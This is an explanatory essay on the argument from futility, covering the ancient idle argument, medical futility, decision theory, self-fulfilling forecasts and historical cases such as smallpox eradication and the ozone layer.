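# Is it worth acting against a catastrophe that may be unpreventable? The argument from futility and its limits

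## What does the argument from futility say?

The argument from futility is the inference from "this catastrophe cannot be prevented" to "there is no reason to act against it". On this view, if nothing will stop the catastrophe, its severity gives nobody a reason to try. People reason this way about climate change, nuclear war and artificial intelligence. In *What's the use in trying?* (2020), Gordon Smith recalled that during the Australian bushfires of early 2020 the climate crisis seemed "as inevitable as it did cataclysmic". The chance of success also matters in just war theory, which addresses when a state may fight, since a war that will clearly fail is hard to justify. *some thoughts about concept of futility* (2013), a blog post, asks whether a soldier has a duty to carry out an order that will achieve nothing except the needless deaths of comrades and civilians.

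Set out in steps, the argument is short:

1. The catastrophe cannot be prevented.
2. An act that cannot achieve its aim has no point.
3. So there is no reason to act against the catastrophe.

The argument sounds like common sense, but line 1 leaves out who cannot prevent the catastrophe, and line 2 leaves out what the aim is. Much of the disagreement about the argument comes from people filling those gaps differently.

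### Four meanings of "cannot be prevented"

Suppose astronomers find a large asteroid on course to hit Earth. Someone who says the impact cannot be prevented might mean any of the following.

- It will happen whatever anyone does. This is fatalism about the impact, and the ancient idle argument, by which a sick person has no reason to call a doctor because recovery or death is already fated, depends on the same thought.
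- No one has the means to stop it. No existing rocket could push the asteroid off its course.
- Others could stop it, but I cannot. The space agencies have a suitable rocket and a schoolteacher in Lisbon does not.
- Someone could stop it, but almost certainly no one will. A mission would have to go from drawing board to launch in eight months, and every part of it would have to work the first time.

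Fatalism, if true, gives line 1 all the support the argument requires. Lack of means gives it less, because people can sometimes acquire the means they lack. If the asteroid is due in forty years, not having a rocket is a reason to start building one, but if it is due in a few days, there is no time to build one and the impact is practically as unavoidable as if it were fated. The schoolteacher's position shows at most that *she* has no reason to act. It doesn't change the agencies' reasons, and she may still have reason to act herself, since she can vote, give money or write to the people who have the rocket.

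Line 1 is false for the eight-month mission, because someone who has a small chance of preventing an outcome can prevent it. Line 2 covers only acts that *cannot* achieve their aim, so the argument needs another premise, that an act very unlikely to achieve its aim has no point. That premise is far easier to doubt, since few people think patients are irrational to accept operations that seldom work.

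In ordinary talk, people confuse these meanings. For example, someone offers evidence that governments will not agree in time, which shows that success is unlikely, and then draws a conclusion that would follow only from fatalism.

### Futility in medicine

Doctors have had to be more exact about the word "futile" than anyone else, because a hospital may claim the right to withhold a futile treatment even when the patient's family begs for it. In *The slipperiness of futility*, Sokol (2009) describes remembering that the Latin *futilis* means "leaky" while at the bedside of a man who was bleeding to death from wounds that no surgeon could close.

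Chwang (2009) holds that "futile" means no more than "useless", and that both words make sense only in relation to a goal. If cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) restarts the heart of a patient in a persistent vegetative state, it is useful for restoring the heartbeat but futile for restoring the patient's quality of life.

Lawrence Schneiderman, Nancy Jecker and Albert Jonsen proposed the best-known definition of medical futility in 1990, based on both odds and quality of life. They proposed that doctors should regard a treatment as futile if they conclude, from their own experience, their colleagues' or published data, that it has been useless in the last 100 cases. They also counted a treatment as futile if the patient's quality of life would be too poor, because it "merely preserves permanent unconsciousness" or never frees the patient from total dependence on intensive care. In *Medical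 Futility* (online 2009), Jecker and Schneiderman wrote that they thought doctors needed such a rule because they increasingly undertake treatments that have no realistic prospect of working. They attributed this to physicians who "never say never", the seductiveness of modern technology and a misplaced fear of lawsuits.

A run of 100 failures does not show that a treatment never works. If the treatment saves a share *p* of patients and the cases are independent, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^100. When *p* is 3 percent, this is 0.97^100, or a little under 5 percent. So doctors who have seen no success in 100 cases can be 95 percent confident only that the true success rate is below about 3 percent. A treatment that saves one patient in a hundred would fail 100 times in a row more than a third of the time. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of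 failures, so doctors would need a run of about 3,000 failures to bring it down to 1 in 1,000.

Schneiderman and his colleagues knew this, and offered the rule as a common-sense cut-off where certainty is out of reach. The case for the rule depends on the harm of trying. If resuscitation works for one patient in a hundred, the other ninety-nine go through a painful procedure, often with broken ribs, without benefiting. That may well be a good reason to stop, but it differs from the reason in line 2 because it weighs the harm of trying against a small chance of benefit. It would lose its force if the treatment were a harmless pill with the same odds.

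Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, call such cut-offs arbitrary, whether set at 1 percent or 0.01 percent. They accept that a patient may reasonably want a treatment that hardly ever works when the alternative is certain death. People also disagree about where to set a threshold. In a Japanese survey, *Can physicians' judgments of futility be accepted by patients?*, 41 percent of the physicians and a third of the laypeople named no threshold. Answers from the rest ranged from 0 to 80 percent among physicians and from 0 to 95 percent among laypeople. The median in both groups was 10 percent, well above what the 100-case rule implies, but about one in six of the laypeople who gave a figure chose zero.

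Evidence of futility can mislead. Once doctors judge a condition hopeless, they withdraw treatment, the patients die, and the deaths go into the record as further proof that the condition was hopeless. Prince and colleagues, who examine whether AI could help with these decisions, expect that a system that used such outcomes as data might make the problem worse.

A respirator often does keep a permanently unconscious patient alive, so counting how often treatment fails cannot settle whether it is futile. Calling it futile means judging that prolonging life in that state is not a worthwhile goal. Robert Truog, Allan Brett and Joel Frader wrote in 1992 that futility's "promise of objectivity can rarely be fulfilled", and Solomon, Lewis and colleagues, in *Futility as a Criterion in Limiting Treatment*, agreed with them that the word too often hides a choice of values. The review *Medical futility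 and its challenges* attributes the difficulty to disagreement over what the goal is and who determines it. It leaves physiological goals to physicians, who alone can decide not to resuscitate a patient whose heart muscle has torn, but bases quality-of-life goals on the wishes and values of patients and their families.

A court faced this conflict in the case of Helga Wanglie, a permanently unconscious woman on a respirator in Minnesota. According to the Center for Practical Bioethics' *The Case of Helga Wanglie*, her hospital asked the court in early 1991 whether its staff had to continue treatment that they considered of no benefit. The court sided with her family, who were determined to do nothing that would shorten her life. The respirator was futile by the 1990 definition, but it met the family's aim for as long as she lived.

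Even when the family decides, the aim may not be the patient's own. Prince and colleagues report that in a third to a half of cases, relatives and other stand-ins misjudge what the patient would want. Legal systems differ on who has the authority to decide. Texas lets doctors withdraw treatment they judge futile after consulting an ethics committee. In Canada, doctors may not stop potentially life-sustaining treatment on their own authority, and either an independent board or the person who decides on the patient's behalf makes the final decision.

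Many professional bodies have moved away from a broad definition of futility. *Medical Futility in End-of-Life Care* (1996), a report by the American Medical Association's ethics council, says that the term's meaning "inherently involves a value judgment". Recommendations from 2015, summarised in the literature review *Going beyond "bad news"*, would reserve the word for the rare treatments that cannot have their intended effect on the body. *The abuse of futility*, by Schneiderman, Jecker and Jonsen, who proposed the 1990 definition, disagrees. It argues that "potentially inappropriate", the phrase that two policy statements used instead, is vague and even misleading in an intensive care unit, and that there is no universal consensus on the definition of death either.

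Chwang thinks the search for a definition went wrong when writers mistook the various reasons a treatment may be useless for different meanings of "useless". A drug may have no effect on the infection, or the patient may be about to die of something else, but the treatment is useless in the same sense in both cases. It is harder to find out whether a treatment is useless than to say what the word means. A doctor and a family who share an aim but disagree about whether the treatment will achieve it need more medical expertise, but more medical evidence will not help them if they disagree about the aim.

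The argument from futility assumes that preventing the catastrophe outright is the only aim worth acting for, a premise its short form omits. Two people may agree that an asteroid will hit and still disagree about whether to dig shelters, because one thinks only of stopping the impact and the other of how many people will survive it. Medicine offers a counterexample to the premise. A dying patient may ask for resuscitation in the hope of living until a daughter's plane lands, and a doctor who answers that it will not cure the cancer has not addressed that hope.

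### Importance, tractability and expected value

Chwang also distinguishes being futile from being *known* to be futile. A doctor can coherently say, "I think the treatment is futile, though I am not sure." Someone who believes that a catastrophe cannot be prevented likewise has some degree of confidence in line 1 and may be wrong. To decide what to do, they need to ask whether success is possible, how much it would be worth, and how much closer a given effort would bring it.

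The *importance* of a problem is how much good it would do to solve it, or to solve a given share of it. A disease that kills a million people a year is more important in this sense than one that kills a thousand, even if nobody knows how to treat either.

*Tractability* is the share of a problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. If doubling the money spent on one disease would remove a tenth of its cases, and doubling the money spent on another would remove a hundredth, the first is more tractable. Tractability comes in degrees, although "cannot be prevented" sounds like a yes-or-no matter. A fatalist puts the tractability of a catastrophe at zero, while someone who thinks prevention is unlikely to succeed puts it above zero, though perhaps not by much.

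The *expected value* of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A ticket with a one in five chance of paying ten dollars, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of two dollars, which is roughly the average payout per ticket over a great many tickets. An act that will almost certainly fail can still have a high expected value if success would be worth enough. People disagree about whether expected value should guide decisions when the chances are very small.

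An invented case makes the disagreements easier to compare. A danger has a 40 percent chance of killing one billion people. A programme costing one billion dollars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping the danger if it would otherwise strike. The other 999 times, the people die and the money is gone. This danger is not unpreventable in the fatalist's sense, and the means of stopping it might exist, but anyone who pays for the programme should expect it to achieve nothing. A doctor following the 100-case rule would very probably call it futile. But that rule is appealing because of the suffering of the ninety-nine patients whom the treatment does not save, whereas the programme's failure would waste money.

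## If the outcome is already fixed, is effort pointless?

A fatalist would deny that the billion-dollar programme has even its 1 in 1,000 chance of helping. Either the danger is going to kill a billion people or it is not, and the money will make no difference either way. This is the idle argument again, with a catastrophe in place of the illness. Greek philosophers called it the *argos logos*, which can also be translated as "lazy argument", because anyone who obeyed it would do nothing at all. Cicero reported it in *On Fate* in the first century BC, and the Christian writer Origen gave an almost identical version about three centuries later. Soto (2024), in *El argumento perezoso y la respuesta de Crisipo*, sets out the structure that the two versions share, following the scholar Susanne Bobzien. For a sick person it goes like this:

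1. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero noticed that the argument works just as well without fate. If it has been either true or false from all eternity that you will recover, the same conclusion follows.

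One reply is to deny that statements about the future are already true or false. On the most common reading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, Aristotle took this view of the statement that there will be a sea battle tomorrow. The sceptic Carneades thought this concession unnecessary. He held that a statement about the future is true because of what later happens, and that its truth does nothing to bring the event about. Cicero similarly writes, in the translation published by the Logic Museum, that people who call future truths unchangeable are merely "explaining the meaning of terms".

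### Chrysippus's reply

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, had a harder task than Carneades. He believed that earlier causes determine every event, so he had to answer the idle argument without denying fate. He did so by disputing the words "whether or not".

Chrysippus held that some outcomes are simple, meaning that they will happen whatever anyone does. Every human being will die, for example. Other outcomes are what he called co-fated, meaning that they are fated only together with the things that produce them. If it is fated that Laius will father Oedipus, it is also fated that he will sleep with a woman. If Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, he must also have an opponent. Chrysippus counted a patient's recovery as co-fated too. If she is going to recover because a doctor treats her, then her calling the doctor is as much fated as her recovery.

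So "it will happen" does not imply "it will happen whatever you do". A patient who is going to recover may be one who would die if she stayed at home. The first two lines of the idle argument hold for simple outcomes but not for co-fated ones, and most of what people try to bring about is co-fated.

In Chrysippus's examples, fathering a child required intercourse in his day and wrestling requires an opponent by definition, but patients often recover without a doctor. Hildebrandt (2022), in *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism*, therefore infers that Chrysippus must have meant something broader, that an outcome is co-fated with whatever was needed to produce it on that occasion.

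His reply depends on the difference between determinism and fatalism. Determinism is the view that earlier causes settle everything that happens, including what people decide. Unlike fatalism, it allows that their decisions affect the outcome. A determinist can believe that the doctor cures the patient, but a fatalist about the illness must think the doctor makes no difference. The Stoics themselves blurred this difference by comparing people to a dog tied to a cart, which goes where the cart goes whether or not it trots along. The image is fatalistic, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Chrysippus probably did not intend it that way, since he thought that people's actions help bring about what is fated.

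### Does the reply give anyone a reason to act?

Soto thinks Chrysippus missed the real challenge, which was to explain what would motivate someone who knows that everything is settled to make an effort. Chrysippus can answer only that the effort is settled too, and Soto finds this circular because it assumes that people are motivated without explaining why they should be. Marcelo Boeri and Ricardo Salles, whom Soto cites, doubt that the reply will convince people who already believe that an act is truly ours only if it was not bound to happen, but they add that the reply does seem to defeat the claim that effort is senseless if fatalism is true. Bobzien asks less of Chrysippus and thinks it is enough for his purposes that the act is in the agent's control and is plausibly a necessary condition of the result.

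Hildebrandt sees a different worry behind the argument. If fate works through me, then my staying on the sofa while a child drowns looks like something that happened to me, as if someone had pushed me, and it is hard to see how anyone could blame me. Her answer draws on another of Chrysippus's comparisons. A push starts a cylinder rolling downhill, but the cylinder rolls because of its shape, and people likewise respond to what they see according to their characters. Philosophers still dispute whether that is enough for responsibility, since nobody chooses the influences that first formed their character.

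Chrysippus's reply matters to the argument from futility mainly because it blocks the inference from a fixed outcome to pointless effort. A patient who wants to live already has a motive for calling a doctor. The idle argument was meant to remove that motive, so if the argument fails, she still has it. Soto is right that Chrysippus offers no new motive, but the patient does not need one. She still needs evidence that doctors help, and Chrysippus shows only that calling one may be part of how she recovers.

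Alexander of Aphrodisias, a follower of Aristotle who wrote around AD 200, argued that it is safer not to believe in fate. If everything is fated, people who deny it are mistaken only in words, because they will do what they were always going to do. But people who wrongly believe that nothing depends on them may leave undone much that they ought to have done. Hildebrandt thinks that this version of the argument escapes Chrysippus's reply, although she doubts that many people would conclude from determinism that their actions make no difference. How fatalistic beliefs affect behaviour is a question for experiments. Even if Alexander is right about which belief is safer, he has given no evidence that determinism is false. The corresponding bet on a catastrophe also risks more than his does, because someone who wrongly believes that a catastrophe can be prevented may spend years and a great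 deal of money trying to prevent it.

### The air raid

Philosophers were still debating the idle argument in the 1990s, as *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995) points out, and people outside philosophy have used it too. Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, recalls that it was very popular in London during the bombing. People said that a bomb either had your number on it or did not. Suppose the siren sounds and you set off for the shelter. A fatalist tells you that either a bomb is going to kill you or it is not. If it is, your precautions will not work, and if it is not, you don't need them.

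Dummett doubted that it helps to deny, with Aristotle, that "you will die in this raid" is true or false yet. The fatalist can start again from the claim that the statement is *going to become* true or going to become false. Dummett looked for the error further on, in the word "if". Suppose that you do go to the shelter and survive. The fatalist reasons as follows:

- You will survive.
- So if you take no precautions, you will survive.
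- So your precautions will not be effective in saving you.

Dummett accepts the fatalist's first inference, to "if you take no precautions, you will survive", when "if" is read as what logicians call the material conditional. In this sense, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false or B is true. But then "if you take no precautions, you will die" is also true, because you do take precautions. Since both statements are true, the fatalist cannot use the first to show that the shelter was useless. In the everyday sense of "if", the two statements would conflict, but the first inference is unjustified, because your surviving in a shelter is no evidence that you would have survived in the street.

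Dummett has shown only that the fatalist's argument does not rule out any precaution. He has not given a test of which precautions work, because by the same logic a rabbit's foot would count as capable of saving anyone who carried one and lived.

The other half of the argument is closer to the case of catastrophe. Dummett accepts that if you are going to die in the raid, any precautions you take will be ineffective, which is true, but only of the precautions you actually take. A man who dies in the street because he ignored the siren took none, and his death doesn't show that he would have died in the shelter. In the same way, a catastrophe that happens may be one that people could have prevented.

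### When the odds do not depend on the act

The same mistake can appear in a decision table. For the invented danger and the billion-dollar programme, there are two choices and two outcomes:

| | The catastrophe happens | The catastrophe does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Fund the programme** | A billion people die and the money is gone | Nobody dies and the money is gone |
| **Do not fund it** | A billion people die | Nobody dies |

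Whichever column is the real one, not funding the programme leaves the world a billion dollars better off. Decision theorists say that one option dominates another when it is better in every column. Dominance is not a decisive reason to keep the money here, because the same reasoning would show that nobody should wear a seat belt. A belt is a slight nuisance both to people who die on the road and to people who don't.

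Comparing the options column by column is valid only if the choice between them does not affect the probability of each column. Here, the programme lowers the chance of catastrophe from 40 percent to 39.96 percent (40 percent times 999/1,000). This reduces the expected number of deaths from 400 million to 399.6 million, a difference of 400,000 that does not appear in any cell of the table.

Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if one does nothing and *q* the probability if one acts. Let *L* be the loss in a catastrophe and *c* the cost of acting, in the same units. Acting reduces the expected loss by (*p* − *q*) × *L* and costs *c*. If *p* equals *q*, which is the independence condition, only the cost remains, and the fatalist is right that the effort is wasted. If *p* is even slightly larger than *q*, the argument from "in either case" is invalid, and whether the effort is worth its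 cost is a separate question.

Three columns would repair the table: the danger would not strike anyway (60 percent), it would strike and the programme would fail (39.96 percent), or it would strike and the programme would stop it (0.04 percent). Funding the programme doesn't change these odds, so we can now compare the options column by column. Not funding is better in the first two columns. The idle argument is persuasive because it omits the third, where not funding leads to a billion deaths.

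*p* and *q* must differ because of what the act brings about. People buy more bottled water before a hurricane, but not buying it doesn't make a hurricane less likely. Dummett set a looser requirement. He imagined a chief who dances for six days so that the young men of his tribe will be brave on a lion hunt, although the hunt is over after four. Dummett thinks the chief has a motive to keep dancing as long as he doesn't know how the hunt went and dancing has gone with bravery in the past, because dancing makes it more probable that the men were brave. Once reliable observers have reported back, dancing would make no significant difference to that probability, so the chief would no longer have that motive. Many decision theorists would say that the last two days of dancing can't influence the hunt and at best give the chief good news about it.

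Some catastrophes meet the independence condition. A gamma-ray burst is a narrow beam of radiation that some collapsing stars emit. If a star that nobody has identified as a threat emitted one toward Earth long ago, no signal of it could arrive first, because the burst travels at the speed of light, and so nobody could turn it aside. For every attempt at prevention, *p* equals *q*, and money spent on stopping the burst would be wasted. The argument from futility therefore succeeds against prevention, but it doesn't show that stored food would be useless to survivors.

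The argument succeeds because nobody can affect the burst, not because the outcome is fixed. On the usual understanding of quantum physics, nothing settles in advance when a particular radium atom will decay, yet worrying will not hurry or delay it. The patient's recovery, by contrast, may have been settled since the beginning of the world and still depend on her calling a doctor. Proving determinism therefore does not help to show that action against a catastrophe is pointless. That requires showing that none of the available acts, including research, would change the odds.

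### Forecasts that change what they predict

Most forecasts of catastrophe combine a view of how the danger works with a guess about what people will do. In a hypothetical river town, the levee has a 90 percent chance of failing in the spring flood if nobody reinforces it, and a 20 percent chance if the whole town helps to sandbag it. Engineers announce that the chance of failure is 90 percent. If the residents decide that the levee is lost and prepare to leave, nobody fills sandbags and the forecast is accurate, partly because people believed it. If the announcement frightens them all into sandbagging the levee, the chance falls to 20 percent and the forecast is no longer accurate.

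Whether an announcement of 20 percent proves accurate also depends on how the residents respond. If bad news makes them give up and good news encourages them to work, either forecast would prove accurate once announced, but if they work when alarmed and relax when reassured, neither would. The engineers can avoid the problem by announcing both figures, 90 percent if nobody helps and 20 percent if everybody does. That forecast remains accurate however the residents respond, and it gives them the *p* and *q* they need for their decision.

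Chrysippus made the same point with an example that survives in a hostile account by the Epicurean Diogenianus. Someone predicts that the boxer Hegesarchus will leave the ring without taking a blow. It would be absurd for Hegesarchus to drop his guard because of the prediction, since it was based on his excellent guard. Similarly, if the engineers forecast a flood because they expected the residents to stay at home, it would be absurd for the residents to stay at home because of the forecast.

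"Inevitable" often means "inevitable if people behave as predicted", and those people cannot use the prediction as a reason to behave that way. Dummett's account of how we know the future helps to explain why. We can predict an event from causal laws, or we can know it will happen because we intend to make it happen. The director of a space agency who knows there will be no mission to deflect an asteroid, because she has decided against one, has the second kind of knowledge, and she loses it if she changes her mind. But if the schoolteacher in Lisbon cannot influence the agency, she can treat its inaction as a fact she has no power to change.

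None of this applies to the gamma-ray burst, which would arrive on the same day however people reacted to the forecast. But where people can affect the outcome, a forecast of disaster that did not come true may have been a bad forecast, or it may have led people to prevent the disaster.

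## How reliable is the judgement that a catastrophe cannot be prevented?

On 21 March 1963, a reporter asked President Kennedy whether, after years of failed talks in Geneva, he still had any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy replied that his hopes were "somewhat dimmed" but that he still hoped (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He was "haunted by the feeling" that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four by 1970, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. At the start of 2026 there were nine, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *World nuclear forces* (2026).

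Kennedy's forecast included the condition "unless we are successful", which people sometimes leave out when they quote his numbers as a failed prophecy. Like the engineers' 90 percent for the levee, his figures described what might happen without an effort he was already making. The reporter came closer than anyone else in the room to calling that effort futile. Less than five months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Nine states have nuclear weapons, so a world of fifteen or twenty was not inevitable. But nobody knows how many states would have built them without these treaties, so the count is much weaker evidence of what prevented that outcome.

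### Smallpox, malaria, ozone and ice

Marcelino Candau, Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), expected the campaign to eradicate smallpox to fail. The WHO's governing body, the World Health Assembly, had rejected eradication as unrealistic in 1955. In 1966 it approved a ten-year plan costing $2.4 million a year, with 60 votes, two more than it needed. Candau opposed the plan and reportedly told Donald Henderson, the American who was to run it, that he wanted an American in charge so that the Americans would get the blame when it failed, according to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*.

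When the campaign to eradicate smallpox got going in 1967, the disease was endemic in 33 countries and infected 10 to 15 million people a year. Health authorities heard of fewer than one case in twenty. The last natural infection occurred in October 1977, according to the obituary *Donald Ainslie (D. A.) Henderson, MD, MPH (1928–2016) Smallpox Eradication* (2017).

Candau had evidence for his view. Earlier campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever and yaws had failed, and the one against malaria was going badly and taking up a fifth or more of the WHO's funds. But by the arithmetic behind the 100-case rule in medicine, four failures justify 95 percent confidence only that the success rate is below about 53 percent. Smallpox also differed from the other diseases in important ways. It had no animal host, whereas yellow fever persists in monkeys, and by about 1950 laboratories could make a good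 freeze-dried vaccine in quantity. *Re-assessing the Foundations*, a history of the programme's early years, reports that smallpox already stood out then as potentially solvable, and that the WHO's regional office for the Americas voted in 1950 to start eradicating it. Informed opinion was therefore divided, and accounts in which the experts all thought eradication impossible make them look worse than they were.

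Candau was right to worry about malaria. The WHO's campaign rid a number of countries of the disease, but the organization gave up its goal of worldwide eradication in 1969, and the goal has not been reached since. Researchers still disagree about whether it makes sense. Many who commented in the survey *Researchers' perceptions of malaria eradication* called eradication impossible, and one epidemiologist called the concept "absurd". A clinician thought that poor countries might eliminate malaria within their borders as they developed, but that eradicating it worldwide was "not realistic".

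Most doubts about saving the ozone layer were about whether the means to do it existed. Manufacturers of chlorofluorocarbons, the ozone-destroying gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, objected that for many uses good substitutes did not exist or would cost too much. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut production anyway, and companies developed the substitutes. In January 2023 a panel of scientists working for the United Nations expected ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040. The manufacturers may have been right about which substitutes were available in 1980, but there was still time to develop better ones.

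Forecasts that it will soon be too late can also be wrong. McKinnon's argument against despair, *Climate Change* (2014), begins with an estimate that three researchers had published in *Nature* the year before. They thought the Arctic's summer sea ice could be gone as early as 2015, and that the warming water would then release 50 billion tonnes of methane from under the East Siberian Sea. They put the cost at $60 trillion or more, not far short of the world economy's total output in 2012. McKinnon inferred that, if the estimate was correct, the world was already locked into the release, with about eighteen months to go. In September 2015, when the ice was at its lowest, more than four million square kilometres of it remained, and the predicted methane release did not happen. The researchers had given 2015 as the earliest date, not the most likely one, so this did not strictly refute them.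 But anyone who had given up in 2014 because the release seemed locked in no longer had that reason by the end of 2015.

### Why a list of failed predictions misleads

Stories like the one about Candau are popular with people who want to encourage action, but they are poor evidence of how often pessimists are wrong. Suppose that over a century experts call 1,000 projects impossible and are right about 990 of them. A writer then collects the ten that succeeded. Every expert in her book is wrong, even though 99% of all the predictions were right. A reader needs the other 990 cases to judge how far to trust the next expert who says "impossible", but hardly anyone writes about an official who correctly doubted the yellow fever campaign.

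People also tend to attempt what looks feasible. Health authorities launched the campaign to eradicate smallpox partly because the vaccine was so good, so its success is weak evidence that we can prevent a danger for which there is nothing like a vaccine.

No list of past catastrophes can include an unpreventable one that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record that the pessimists were right. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom raised a similar point in 2005 about particle accelerators, which smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Physicists had argued that these machines could not destroy the Earth, because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years and the Earth is still here. But even if such collisions usually destroyed planets, everyone alive to consider the question would be on a planet that had survived. *Probing the Improbable*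 (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and still found the risk to be less than one in a trillion per year. By 2005, one American accelerator had been running for five years on the basis of a flawed safety report.

There is also a bias in the pessimists' favour. People who think a task is impossible do not attempt it, and the fact that nobody has done it then seems to confirm their view. Withdrawing treatment makes a condition look hopeless in the same way. If three delegates had withheld their votes in 1966, smallpox might have gone on killing people for many more years, and Candau's pessimism might have seemed realistic.

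For these reasons, we cannot calculate from the record how often judgements of impossibility are mistaken, but it does show that capable people with relevant evidence sometimes get them wrong.

### What if the argument for impossibility is flawed?

Even a low rate of error matters when a claim is extreme. Ord and colleagues began with the opposite kind of extreme claim, an expert report which finds that a catastrophe has only a one in a billion chance of happening. That figure is the probability of the catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. Let X be the event in question and A the statement that the argument is sound, and read the upright bar as "given that". Then:

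P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the report looks solid enough that the chance of a serious flaw is only one in a thousand, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's own figure of one in a billion, so nearly all of the total risk comes from the possibility of a mistake in the report.

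*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole made in the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth. No one can be that sure they have made no error. The paper also quotes the particle physicist Lisa Randall, who wrote in another context that a prediction of low risk is "meaningless" when the uncertainty in its assumptions is much greater than the risk.

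Ord and colleagues note that the same correction lowers estimates that are extremely high. It therefore applies to someone who is certain that a catastrophe will happen whatever people do. Let X now be the event that an effort prevents the catastrophe, and suppose there is an argument that this is impossible. If the argument is sound, the chance of success is zero. Give the argument a 5 percent chance of being flawed, and give the effort a 10 percent chance of success if it is:

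P(success) = 0 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005

That is half of one percent, or 1 in 200, five times the chance that the billion-dollar programme had of stopping its danger. For anyone who accepts the 5 and the 10 percent, it is also a minimum, because many arguments for impossibility, even if sound, show only that success is very unlikely, and then the first half of the sum is slightly above zero. McKinnon observes that a judgement of impossibility often turns out on inspection to be a judgement of extreme improbability.

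### Where do the two percentages come from?

An argument with five steps, each 99 percent certain and independent of the others, has about a 5 percent chance of containing an error, since 0.99⁵ is roughly 0.95. Few arguments about what governments or companies will do have steps that certain.

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often careful people make mistakes. One statistical estimate implied that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. In hospitals, where mistakes can kill, about 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations involve the wrong dose. A safety analysis for the American accelerator had around thirty steps. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of error overall, compared with a calculated risk of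 less than two in a billion per year.

"Probing the Improbable" sorts errors by whether they lie in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because his theory was inadequate: nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth from within. The designers of an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. An argument that the world cannot meet some climate target can fail in any of these ways, for example by leaving out a technology that later becomes cheap.

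The 10 percent chance of success if the argument is flawed is harder to defend. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and finding a mistake in a proof that a disease is ineradicable does not show how to eradicate it. Ord and colleagues concede that the matching figure in their formula, the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, is the hardest part to estimate. In the futility case, if the effort would succeed only once in 10,000 times even supposing the argument is flawed, the overall chance of success drops from 1 in 200 to 1 in 200,000. Anyone proposing the effort therefore has to explain how it might work. Without that requirement, the calculation would support efforts with no plausible way of working, such as carrying a lucky charm, because the argument against them might contain an error.

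Ord and colleagues answer a similar worry. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, but no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the possibilities cancel. Efforts to prevent a catastrophe can also backfire, and if an effort is as likely to cause the catastrophe as to prevent it, there is no net gain.

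The best justification for a figure below half of one percent is a second argument that does not depend on the first. If two independent arguments for impossibility each have a 5 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25 percent. With the same 10 percent chance of success if they are, the overall chance of success falls to 1 in 4,000. A physicists' report on the Large Hadron Collider combines arguments in this way. It argues that black holes should evaporate almost at once, and that one that did not evaporate would be unlikely to become dangerous by losing its electric charge. It adds that a black hole that lasted and lost its charge would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet or belong to a kind that would already have destroyed stars astronomers can still see. But two studies that rely on the same economic model are hardly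 more reassuring than one, because an error in the model would undermine both.

Outsiders can also repeat the calculations, or a second team can look for flaws in the first team's argument. The argument is more reliable if the theory behind it has passed many tests. The case against deflecting a gamma-ray burst relies on the fact that nothing can travel faster than light, and the evidence for that limit is so extensive that 5 percent would be far too high an estimate of the chance of error. Claims that nations will never cooperate lack comparable evidence.

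Ord and colleagues apply their reasoning to their own paper. If there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that people should take such arguments at face value, then in the futility case a tenth of the half percent remains, or 1 in 2,000. Even serious doubt about the method therefore does not reduce the estimate to zero. The method would equally reduce the confidence of someone who was certain that a campaign would succeed.

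### Who finds the claim useful?

People sometimes call an effort futile without having examined the odds. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1988) studied this claim as a move in political debate. He named it the futility thesis, which holds that attempts at change come to nothing because whatever changes is "surface, facade, cosmetic" and the deep structures of society stay as they were. In his view, it appeals to opponents of reform because they live in an age that admires progress, so they seldom attack a popular aim directly. Instead, they endorse the aim, sincerely or not, and argue that the proposed means will fail.

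The political theorist John Dunn (1991) argues in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman* that being told an attractive action will have no important consequences is a much less pressing reason to avoid it than being assured that its consequences will be disagreeable. A resident of the river town who is told that sandbags are useless may still help fill them if she has a free afternoon.

Hirschman never thought that only conservatives argue like this. In a note to his lecture, he says that people out of power, whatever their politics, will call their rulers' policies futile when they can do so plausibly. The book that grew out of the lecture has a chapter on progressives, some of whom argue that it is futile to stand in the way of history.

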